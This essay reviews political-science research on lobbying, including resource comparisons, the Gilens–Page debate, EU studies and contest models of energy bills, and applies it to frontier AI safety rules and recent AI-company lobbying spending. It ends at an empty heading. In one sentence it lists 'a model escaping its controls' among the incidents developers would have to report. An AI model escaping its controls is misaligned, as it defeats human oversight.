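# What Research on Corporate Lobbying Predicts for AI Safety Regulation

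## What lobbying is, how it is measured, and which AI rules are at stake

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a public decision, together with the work that supports that contact. The decision may be a law, a rule that an agency writes under an existing law, a government contract or a budget item. Companies, unions, charities, universities and cities all lobby. Economists and political scientists have studied the effects of lobbying for decades, mostly in drugs, finance, energy and telecommunications, which have long been regulated. Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are only a few years old, and there are too few of them to study with most of the same methods. Most of the evidence on how company money is likely to affect AI safety rules therefore comes from the older industries.

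### Lobbying and its neighbors

A campaign contribution is money given to a candidate, party or political committee. US law treats it separately from lobbying and requires separate reports to a different office. A company may not give to federal candidates from its own funds, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC) that its employees pay into. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one up in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the committee will give to candidates of both parties using voluntary employee contributions, which the law caps at $5,000 per person per year.

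Much larger sums pass through super PACs, though this money does not count as lobbying. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies can contribute to one directly. By spring 2026, the tech industry's super PAC money for that year's midterm elections totaled more than $190 million, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

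The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the firms or lobbying shops that deal with government. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. A firm can lobby hard without achieving capture, and an agency that hires all its staff from one industry may come to share that industry's views with hardly any lobbying. Captured regulation can be strict, since rules that large firms can afford to follow may keep small ones out. This matters for AI because some developers are pro-regulation firms, meaning that they publicly support binding rules on their own industry. Such a firm may want safer products, protection from rivals, or both, and observers cannot tell which from its public support alone.

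### What AI safety rules would require

Proposals to regulate frontier AI mostly combine the same few duties. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. It would have to publish a safety plan stating which risks it looks for and what it will do if it finds them, so that a regulator can hold it to the plan. It would also have to report serious incidents, such as a model being stolen or escaping its controls, to an agency within a fixed time. Outside auditors would check whether the developer had followed its plan. The costs of these duties differ a good deal. Publishing a plan is cheap for a company that already has one, while an audit that can hold up a release may be very expensive. A company that supports "AI safety rules" in general can still fight over every important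 detail, including which models the rule covers, how large the fines are, and who picks the auditor.

Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a provision that would in effect have barred states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed it that July. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, OpenAI and Google had pushed for the provision, arguing that a patchwork of state laws creates legal uncertainty and stifles innovation. Anthropic opposed it. The effect of preemption on safety depends on what Congress replaces the state laws with. If Congress bars state rules and writes none of its own, developers have no binding rules. If it enacts a strict federal standard, people in most states could be better protected than before, since most states would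 have had nothing comparable. Preemption would also allow companies and their opponents to focus their lobbying on Congress instead of following bills in fifty state capitals.

### How a lobbying disclosure is put together

Most of what we know about US lobbying comes from lobbying disclosures, the quarterly federal reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. In them, firms and lobbyists state how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on and which bodies they contacted. For example, Anthropic (2026) filed its disclosure for the first quarter of 2026 on April 20.

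Anthropic reported a single figure of $1,560,000 in lobbying expenses. An organization with its own lobbyists, like Anthropic, reports what it spent, while a lobbying firm reports its income from each client. Both give a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Of the three accounting methods available, Anthropic chose the one that follows the Act's own definitions. The other two use definitions from the tax code, which include some state lobbying and some appeals to the public, so two companies' totals may not cover the same activities.

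For the issues it lobbied on, Anthropic picked three codes from the official list (computer industry, science and technology, defense) and wrote a description under each. The descriptions cover export controls on chips, permits for energy infrastructure, health care, children's online safety, the federal budget and the terms on which the Defense Department buys AI. The entry closest to safety rules is "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards." The descriptions under the computer and science codes are identical, so a researcher who counts issue entries will count the same work twice.

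The filing then names the bodies that the lobbyists contacted, which were the House, the Senate and the White House Office, but no individual members or officials. It lists the seven lobbyists last, with any earlier government posts they had to report, which gives some evidence of the revolving door between government and lobbying. Three reported such a post. One had worked for a House committee, one had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and one had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026.

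Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the following quarter, April to June, covers more issues, with seven issue codes and more than a dozen named bills. It also adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted. It lists the same seven lobbyists but leaves the column for former government posts blank, because a filer has to report those only once, when a lobbyist first appears. A researcher who used only this filing to study the revolving door would count no former officials among the seven, although there are at least three.

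The form has no line for a company's position on a bill or its spending on each issue. These two filings show that Anthropic lobbied on AI standards, but not whether it asked for stricter or looser ones, or how much of its budget went to the subject.

### How much the companies spend

The table below shows federal lobbying spending by the six companies that matter most here. Meta's 2025 total is the sum of the four quarterly figures in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The second article also gives the late-2025 figures for Nvidia and OpenAI. The 2025 totals for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft are Issue One's, as Raw Story reported them, and Anthropic's is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Issue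 One's first-quarter analysis and its follow-up, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 3.3 (Jul–Dec only) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 (Jul–Dec only) | 1.0 | 1.2 |

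Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The AI specialists OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

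That $7.5 million does not belong in the table. If it is 23 percent more than the quarter before, the three companies must have spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies and months add up to $4.4 million. The two groups are evidently counting different things. Adding outside lobbying firms' reports to those of the companies that hire them could produce such a gap, because a company's own reported expenses already include those fees, but it is unclear whether that happened here. Similarly, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. Growth within one series is much more reliable than a comparison between two.

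Spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times that a year later. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent only about half as much as Meta in the second quarter of 2026. Older industries spend far more. Drug and health-product companies spend several times as much in a year as all six companies in the table combined, according to industry totals that the research group OpenSecrets compiles from the same disclosures. Finance, insurance and real estate together spend even more, and energy and telecommunications also outspend the six.

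Meta's $26 million covers many issues besides AI, as does the lobbying of all the big technology firms, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). In the second quarter of 2025, Meta's lobbyists worked on AI, misinformation, radio spectrum, liability for what users post, digital trade and children's online safety. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists tax, software patents and copyright among Microsoft's issues in early 2026. Because the form does not split spending by issue, nobody outside these companies can say what share went to AI, let alone to AI safety. The problem is milder for a company that sells only AI, though Anthropic's filings show that much of its lobbying concerns procurement, chips and energy.

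Counting by subject instead of by company has the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Any such count needs a rule for how much of a fee to assign to AI when the filing also covers other subjects. Counting the whole fee makes the total too high, though the trend is probably real.

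Other spending never enters the company totals at all:

- Lobbying of state governments goes into fifty separate state systems with different rules. For AI this is a large gap, because states have written most of the binding rules.
- Trade associations file under their own names. TechNet, which represents technology companies, spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first, up from $123,000 a year before.
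- Policy nonprofits and think tanks that publish research or run advertisements may never make the kind of direct contact that the Act covers, whoever pays for them.
- Some people who shape lobbying do not count as lobbyists, since the Act exempts those who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on it. Nor does it generally cover what an executive says as a member of an official advisory panel. Issue One notes that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia both sit on a White House council on AI.

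### Why influence is hard to measure

Even perfect totals would measure only the effort put into lobbying. Measuring its effect requires knowing what would have happened to the rule or bill without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. Researchers have to infer this counterfactual from other bills, other firms or other years, and the inference easily goes wrong because firms choose when and where to lobby. A small invented example shows how bad this selection problem can be.

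A hypothetical firm faces twenty bills, each of which would cost it money. Without lobbying, ten popular bills would each have an enactment probability (chance of becoming law) of 70 percent, and ten weaker bills would each have a probability of 40 percent. The firm expects to lose on the popular bills, so it spends $1 million against each of them and nothing on the rest. If this lowers each popular bill's probability by 30 percentage points, to 40 percent, the lobbying stops an average of three of the seven popular bills that would otherwise have passed. An average of four bills then pass in each group, so a researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that lobbying has no effect. If lobbying lowered the probability by only 10 points, an average of six lobbied bills would pass, compared with four of the others, and the researcher might conclude that a firm's opposition helps a bill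 pass.

The error can also make lobbying look effective when it does nothing. For example, the firm might spend its money opposing ten bills that each have only a 10 percent chance of passing anyway, perhaps because its friends run the committee. Even if the money has no effect, one in ten of the lobbied bills will pass, compared with four in ten of the rest.

Anthropic's record roughly fits the first pattern. Axios links the company's record lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026 to its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. Its spending set another record the next quarter, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took its models offline. The company thus fared worst with the federal government when it spent the most on lobbying, but its trouble with the government more likely caused much of the lobbying than resulted from it.

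Opposing lobbies also make influence hard to measure, because their effects can cancel out. In the example of the ten popular bills, a consumer group that raised each bill's chance by 30 points would bring it back to 70 percent, the same as with no lobbying. Each side's lobbying would have a large effect given what the other side was doing, but their combined effect would be zero. Economists treat such cases as contests, and some estimates for climate legislation use a contest model. The AI case with the clearest opposing sides so far is the 2025 fight over preemption, which OpenAI and Google supported and Anthropic opposed. The provision failed, but that does not show that OpenAI and Google lack influence, because they may have brought it much closer to passing than it would otherwise have come.

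Lobbying's effect is also hard to measure on proposals that never reach a vote. POGO cites a count by the American Action Forum, a policy nonprofit, of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of which the group classes as aimed at mitigating harms. Most bills in any Congress die without a floor vote. Lobbying may have killed some of these, while others never had a chance, and the public record seldom shows which. If legislators never draft a bill because they expect opposition, there is no record at all. Votes can also mislead if lobbying changed a bill's text beforehand. Issue One alleges that Meta tried to insert legal immunity from child-safety claims into a Senate bill on child safety. Had Meta succeeded, a researcher counting votes would have recorded the bill's passage as a defeat for the company.

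Researchers deal with these problems in two main ways. Some look for a natural experiment, an event outside the actors' control that changes lobbying, money or access almost at random. Others build a structural model, which describes mathematically how the actors choose, and fit it to the data to calculate outcomes that nobody observed. Natural experiments are rare and tend to concern narrow questions. Structural models can address the broad question directly, but their answers are only as reliable as their assumptions about what firms know and want.

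### Exchange, information and help to allies

The findings we should expect also depend on how lobbying works. The oldest account treats it as exchange. The firm offers campaign money or the prospect of a later job, and the politician offers policy in return. The exchange can rest on a tacit understanding, since an explicit bargain would be a crime. If this account is right, influence should grow with money, the money should go to politicians who have power over the issue and could be persuaded, and their votes on legislation should shift after they receive it. The exchange should also be harder to carry out when an issue has high salience, meaning the public and the press are paying attention, because the politician then loses support among voters.

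Another account treats lobbying as a source of information that lawmakers lack. A company's engineers can judge what a testing rule would cost and whether it would detect any problems more easily than the bill's sponsor can. But the company has a reason to exaggerate, so lawmakers should discount its claims unless it would suffer for lying, an opponent is ready to expose a lie, or it is arguing against its own apparent interest. On this view, lobbying matters most on technical questions where one side holds the facts, and expertise and reputation matter more than spending. Lobbying may even improve the law. Frontier AI fits these conditions unusually well because developers know things about their models that nobody in government does. A firm that supports regulation might therefore be especially persuasive when it testifies that a rule is workable, at least until lawmakers suspect that the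 rule would hurt its rivals more.

Neither of these accounts explains well why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, since there is little point in buying or persuading an ally. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) argue that legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to pursue. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft language and a count of likely votes lets a legislator get more done on one issue with the same time and staff. The legislator then puts more effort into that issue without changing their opinion of it, much as a matching grant makes a town more willing to build a road.

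Under this account, studies of how members vote should find little effect even where lobbying matters a great deal, because lobbying acts earlier, on which bills get written, amended and pushed through committee. Lobbying should also work only where there are allies to help, which makes elections more important to a lobby than they first appear. The account also complicates the selection problem, because if firms mostly lobby their allies, legislators who meet more often with a company's lobbyists will vote its way more often even if the meetings changed no votes.

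## Studies of many issues at once: how often the side with more money wins

Firms choose which issues to lobby on, so a few famous cases are weak evidence about lobbying in general. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) instead uses a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on. The team picked organizations from federal lobbying disclosures, giving more weight to those that filed more, and asked a staff lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, ranging from permanent trade relations with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue through two Congresses, about four years.

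They then sorted the people and groups active on each issue into sides, each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides, of which 130 wanted to change policy and 84 defended existing policy. The team looked up each organization's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, lobbyists, former officials on the payroll, members and assets. They added these up within each side and combined ten measures into one index of resources. A side scored 2 if it got all it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if it got nothing.

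The correlation between a side's resources and its score was 0.08, so resources accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in success. The table below compares the sides within each issue, using figures from *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008), a lecture given shortly before the book came out.

| Resource | Issues on which the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
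|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |
| Members | 50% | 58 |
| Allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials | 60% | 48 |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 78% | 23 |

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60. In their data, it won 52 percent of the time. With only 58 issues, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 39 and 65 percent, which rules out 80 percent but not 60.

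The figure for high-level allies needs more caution. A July 2008 manuscript of the book put it at 45 percent of 31 issues, while Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, cite 78 percent from the published book. The later count leaves out ties, which may explain the increase. Mahoney and Baumgartner also show that officials tend to take the lead on an issue when they see that the side they favor already has large lobbying resources. Some of the apparent influence of allies may therefore be the indirect influence of money, and some may come from officials joining a side that was going to win anyway.

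### Why the richer side wins so little

Part of the answer is that the two sides usually have similar resources. Businesses were on opposing sides of most of the 98 issues, and rich organizations often teamed up with poor ones. This was so even though corporations and trade associations account for over 84 percent of what interest groups spend on federal lobbying, and ideological and single-issue membership groups for 2 percent (de Figueiredo and Richter 2013, *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*). Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. The side defending existing policy was much richer on seven of them and kept that policy on six. The side seeking change was much richer on the other twelve and got some change on five. Baumgartner and colleagues take this as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced. That is plausible for the defenders,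 though seven cases are very few, but not for the challengers, because five in twelve is almost exactly the rate of change across all 98 issues.

Resources have a moderate effect in a statistical model that holds other factors constant. When a defending side moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents, its chance of keeping policy unchanged for two years rises from 76 to 94 percent. The same move raises a challenger's chance of getting some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the advantage of having more resources is weaker for defenders and gone for challengers, so in this sample money delayed change more reliably than it determined the final result. The president had a larger effect than money. When the administration pushed for change, the chance that existing policy would survive two years fell from 88 to 29 percent.

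McKay (2013), in *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy, but it can buy things*, reached a similar result from a large survey of lobbyists. Wealthier groups did not necessarily succeed more often. Lobbyists succeeded more often when they had more government experience or worked in more venues, and money can help a group gain both advantages.

A proposal can also fail without anyone opposing it. In *Does Money Buy Power?*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) describe the campaign to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed repeal, including phone companies with plenty of money and consumer groups with a good public image. The House passed it in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities. A last-minute attempt to pass it as part of a spending bill failed when the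 president vetoed the bill for other reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that would have paid for repeal was gone.

Still, business has an advantage when nobody opposes it. Four researchers who returned to the same 98 issues report in Good Authority, a political science site, that business and citizen groups did equally well against opposition. Unopposed business groups often got what they wanted, while policymakers mostly ignored unopposed citizen groups. One reason may be that the unopposed business requests, such as money for Army helicopters, were easier to grant. Another may be that companies have the resources to pursue many small goals at once, while a citizen group has to save its staff for the biggest fights.

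### What the 60 percent figure means

The synopsis of Baumgartner and colleagues' book states that "sixty percent of recent lobbying campaigns failed to change policy", a figure journalists and advocates have repeated ever since. The book counts issues, not campaigns. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. After two years, it had not changed on 68, so the figure also depends on how long the issues are tracked.

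On those 58 issues, the lobbyists defending existing policy won. For the lobbyists who wanted change, 60 percent is probably too low a failure rate. There were 130 sides seeking change, but policy changed on only 40 issues. If one side got its way on each of those 40, about 70 percent of the campaigns for change failed.

The New York Times covered the book on a blog under the headline "Lobbying Often Yields Nothing." Drutman (2010), in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, replied that lobbyists had succeeded 40 percent of the time, which he considered astonishing given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. But some of the 40 changes were defeats for lobbyists who had opposed them, and others might have happened with no lobbying at all. Neither the 40 percent of issues where policy changed nor the 60 percent where it stayed the same measures the effect of lobbying. The count does show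 that existing policy is hard to change, no matter who is lobbying to change it.

### The preferences of the rich

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether people favored a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. According to Vote Earth Now's *Study*, one of many popular accounts that cited this work to call the United States an oligarchy, the government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only one in five affluent Americans supported and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. Gilens and Page also scored how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed each change. When they put all three measures in one equation, the views of the affluent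 and of organized groups predicted adoption, while the views of the average citizen had almost no predictive power.

The main statistical objection is that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to estimate each group's influence separately. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. When the majorities disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir added that the original model explains very little of the variation in outcomes and could understate the influence of ordinary citizens even if it were substantial.

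Gilens and Page replied that the middle class can get the policies it wants without having influenced them. If it gets them only when the affluent want them too, it would lose whenever the two groups disagreed. They also objected to counting majorities, because this treats a question that 51 percent of one group and 49 percent of the other support as a real disagreement. They argue that policy follows the affluent when the gap in support is wide. This is a fair answer to the claim that the two groups have equal power, but it means the estimates rest on a small share of the questions. "Affluent" here means people at about the 90th percentile of income, who are more often well-off professionals than company owners.

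Gilens and Page's result for interest groups is the one that bears on lobbying, and it appears to conflict with the null result of Baumgartner and colleagues. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile them. Gilens and Page recorded the positions of a small set of entrenched groups, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues added up the resources of everyone on each side. Policy could tend to follow the top groups while extra spending by the rest cancels out. But the top groups may also be good at backing proposals that were likely to pass, and neither dataset can rule that out.

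### When business loses in Europe

Mahoney (2007), in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, interviewed 149 advocates in Washington and Brussels about 47 randomly chosen issues. The nature of the issue explained who succeeded better than the differences between the two political systems did. But American outcomes were more often winner-take-all and favored wealthier business interests, while more advocates in Brussels got part of what they wanted. Mahoney attributes this difference to the American combination of direct elections and private campaign money.

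Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, went further and found that business usually does worse than citizen groups. They studied 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials helped them to identify 112 disputed points and to place each group's preferred outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final result and the fallback, meaning what would apply if no law passed. A group's success is then

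|preferred outcome − fallback| − |preferred outcome − final result|.

For example, the fallback in a dispute over tire noise was no tighter limit (0), which was also what tire and car makers wanted. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The law came out at 75, so the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75 and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

By this measure, 39 percent of business actors gained and 44 percent lost, while 65 percent of citizen groups gained and 12 percent lost. Much of this gap comes from the formula. About 36 percent of the business actors wanted exactly the fallback, so they could not score above zero even if they defeated the proposal completely. Among the remaining business actors, roughly 60 percent gained, which is close to the rate for citizen groups. The finding therefore mostly reflects what reaches the EU's agenda. The Commission proposes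 regulation that many firms do not want, and most of what it proposes becomes law, so defenders of existing policy start from a much weaker position than they do in Washington.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Flawed methodology and assumptions behind claim that business is losing* (2015) also criticizes the study, arguing that once some regulation is unavoidable, a weaker or later rule is a victory for industry. The campaign group's example is the limit on carbon dioxide from cars, which the industry weakened and delayed between 2006 and 2008 but the researchers scored as a draw. Dür and his coauthors replied that they had deliberately measured what each group wanted, because otherwise any group could look successful by lowering its ambitions. That is a sensible way to measure satisfaction, but the critics' comparison is better for measuring influence, which should be judged against the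 rule that would have passed without the lobbying, not against having no rule. Dür and his coauthors acknowledge that success in their sense need not be influence.

Their comparisons within the business group are more informative, because they do not depend on how business and citizen groups differ. The average business score was higher on points with little conflict among interest groups (9.6) than on points with a lot (−8.7). It was also higher where governments only had to consult the European Parliament (23.6) than where the Parliament had an equal say (−2.6).

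### Quiet politics

Mark Smith found something similar in a study of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. As Baumgartner and colleagues summarize it, the Chamber was largely unable to get what it wanted. It has members in almost every industry, so it can take a firm stand only on issues that unite them, such as labor law or health-care costs. These tend to be the issues that voters are most likely to notice, and they also rouse unions, consumer groups and environmentalists and divide the parties.

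In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains business influence mainly by salience, or how much voters care about an issue. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Most voters never think about such rules, so politicians gain nothing by mastering them and leave the details to managers who know the subject. Managers then win through their expertise and their seats on the working groups that draft the rules. Once voters start to care, politicians can win or lose office over the issue, and the managers' expertise counts for much less.

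The EU's data protection law fits this well. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Amazon, eBay and other large technology firms were on their way to weakening the law when a website, lobbyplag.eu, showed that members of the European Parliament had copied hundreds of amendments word for word from lobbyists' papers. The public outcry strengthened the majority's opposition to the firms. The case is useful because the firms, the bill and the legislators stayed the same while public attention changed. But the claim that the firms had been about to win is the campaign group's judgment.

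The Clinton administration issued ergonomics standards to reduce injuries from repetitive work, and business groups wanted them repealed. The issue got a good deal of press coverage and set business against labor, so both Smith and Culpepper would lead us to expect business to have trouble winning. Yet the government overturned the standards after George W. Bush took office in 2001. The Good Authority article lists this with several other business victories that drew heavy coverage, including repeal of the estate tax. It also lists some victories for citizen groups that drew less coverage, such as limits on chlorine byproducts in drinking water. In the ergonomics case, an election had changed who was in power, and that outweighed the attention. Press coverage is also only a rough guide to whether voters care enough to punish anyone.

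The evidence from the 98 issues that salience matters is weak at best. Policy changed on 33 percent of the issues with low or moderate salience and on 56 percent of those with high or very high salience. This difference could be due to chance, according to the study's own test, and reporters may pay more attention to an issue when a change is coming.

### What these comparisons miss

Which side had more money on each of the 98 issues was not random, so the selection problem remains. Opposing lobbies may also cancel each other out. On the issues where policy did not change, the two sides' resources had a correlation of 0.44.

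Baumgartner's lecture points to another reason to expect a null result. Suppose policy simply reflects the power of the interests around it, plus some random error. A change in policy then reflects a change in power, plus error. Power shifts little within four years, so the policy changes a researcher sees in that time will be mostly random. A study of those changes could therefore find no advantage for the rich even if they had long ago shaped the existing rules to give them nearly everything they wanted.

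These studies also miss proposals that nobody made. Dür and colleagues start from bills that the Commission had already published, and they note that business may be good at keeping other matters off the agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues start earlier, with anything a lobbyist was working on, but their sample leans toward Congress and probably undercounts technical disputes inside agencies, where business may well do better. Starting from successful reforms creates the opposite bias. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes a study of 790 significant policy changes since 1945. Historians often credited interest groups for these changes, but a list of changes leaves out the campaigns that failed to produce one.

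### What follows for AI rules

For frontier AI in the United States, the best-supported prediction is that blocking or delaying a law will be easier than passing one, and that spending will help more with delay than with passage. If AI resembles the 98 issues, policy will stay the same on more than half of the AI questions that lobbyists take up over any two Congresses. AI companies start with an advantage that older industries had to build, because a new field usually has few binding rules. But when they want a new law, such as federal preemption of state AI laws, they face the same obstacles as advocates of mandatory testing. The prediction would be wrong if well-funded companies regularly got new federal statutes passed within a single Congress without White House support. In the EU, where most proposals pass, companies should gain more from weakening and postponing rules than from trying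 to stop them.

The evidence also suggests, though less firmly, that the industry's advantage will shrink when voters are paying attention. Companies will probably do better on which models a rule covers or who picks the auditor than on whether a widely reported bill passes, and any lasting public anger over AI and data centers would probably widen that gap. If companies win as often on heavily covered issues as on those that only specialists follow, then the argument that public attention weakens the industry is wrong for AI. A change of administration could also outweigh the effect of public attention, as happened with the ergonomics standards.

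## Estimates of what lobbying did to energy and climate bills

Two structural models of US energy and climate legislation estimate how much lobbying changed a proposal's odds, which counting the richer side's wins cannot show. Both treat lobbying as a contest between supporters and opponents. In one, lobbying changed an average energy proposal's chance of enactment by about 0.05 percentage points, while in the other it lowered a single climate bill's chance by 13 percentage points.

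### The contest model

In a contest model, each side decides how much to spend, and the enactment probability depends on both sums. The money is gone whoever wins. For a bill with one group on each side, a simple version is

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A), with F = f × x^g and A = a × y^g

- p is the enactment probability once both sides have lobbied.
- π is the enactment probability if nobody lobbies.
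- x is what the supporters spend, and y is what the opponents spend.
- f and a measure how effective each side's money is.
- g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly returns diminish. The lower it is, the less each extra dollar adds.

Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing without lobbying (π = 0.5), f and a are both 0.1, g is 0.5, and spending is in millions of dollars. If opponents spend $1 million and supporters spend nothing, A is 0.1 and the bill's chance falls to 0.5/1.1, or 45.5 percent. If opponents instead spend $9 million, it falls to 38.5 percent. The first million therefore lowers the bill's chance by 4.5 points, and the next eight million lower it by only 7 more. If each side spends $4 million, F and A are both 0.2 and the bill's chance is 0.7/1.4, or 50 percent, the same as without lobbying.

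The model also predicts that a group will keep spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar in expected benefit. If this bill would cost its opponents $100 million and nobody lobbies for it, they would spend about $3.2 million. That would lower the bill's chance of passing by 7.6 percentage points, which is worth $7.6 million to them. The average return is high because the earlier dollars earn more than the last one.

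### 538 energy proposals

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, fitted a contest model to the energy proposals of the 2007–2008 Congress. Counting whole bills instead would have been misleading. For example, a 2008 energy bill that would have extended a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress put the credit into the law that bailed out the financial industry. Tracking only the bill would have recorded a win for solar companies as a defeat.

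To follow proposals from bill to bill, Kang split more than 11,000 bills into sections, used a program to find those with energy-related words in their titles, and read these to pick out the 2,279 that directly concerned energy companies. Kang then scored each pair of sections on how similar their word counts were, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. Kang treated pairs scoring at least 0.985 as the same text. One tax credit, for electricity from marine sources, appeared in identical words in 32 sections. Kang then merged sections that differed in wording but dealt with the same issue and affected the industry in the same direction. This left 538 policies from 445 bills. Five of the bills and 45 of the policies became law.

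The players in the model are four coalitions that represent coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables. They are made up of 42 large firms and trade associations, with each electric utility grouped by its main fuel. Together they accounted for two-thirds of the $608 million the energy sector spent on lobbying over the two years. Kang left out environmental groups, which spent $35 million.

The raw numbers illustrate the selection problem. When all four coalitions lobbied on a policy, it became law 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent when at least one coalition stayed out. Policies passed more often when both sides lobbied (14 percent) than when only supporters did (8 percent), presumably because coalitions lobbied on the proposals that had a real chance of passing.

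Kang had no data on each policy's chance of passing without lobbying, or on how much was spent lobbying on each policy, so the model fills these gaps with assumptions. Kang assumed that a coalition lobbies on a policy only if it expects to gain more than it spends, that it keeps spending until the last dollar returns only a dollar, and that it pays $5,000 to get started. Kang also assumed that a policy's chance without lobbying depends on opinion polls, on whether the policy regulates or spends, and on a random component. Kang then estimated how effective the money was and how much the policies were worth by finding the values that best reproduced which policies passed, who lobbied on each, and how much each coalition spent in total.

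The model fits the data decently but not perfectly. Twenty-seven policies authorized a stated sum of federal spending, mostly for renewable energy, and the average sum was $736 million. This is close to the model's estimate of $770 million for the average value to the renewables coalition of a policy that affects it directly. However, the model predicts that 5 percent of the policies nobody lobbied on would pass, but none of them passed.

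On average, lobbying changed a policy's probability of enactment by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. The largest effect on any policy was about 0.4 points. At least one coalition lobbied on 460 of the policies. Multiplying the average effect by 460 implies that roughly $207 million of energy lobbying had about a one in four chance of changing the outcome of even one proposal in the whole Congress.

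The total effect of lobbying was small mainly because money had little effect even when nobody spent against it. Opposing lobbies explain only a little of the small total, because where both sides lobbied, about 20 percent of their effects canceled out.

Kang also tracked the 493 failed policies through the next two Congresses. About a third reappeared in new bills, but only two became law, both of which addressed oil spills and passed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Lobbying money mostly delayed policy change on the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, but for these energy policies a delay of one Congress usually meant defeat for at least six years.

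Kang's study, like the earlier ones, covers only proposals that someone made, so it does not show that policy would be the same without lobbying.

### How a tiny effect can pay

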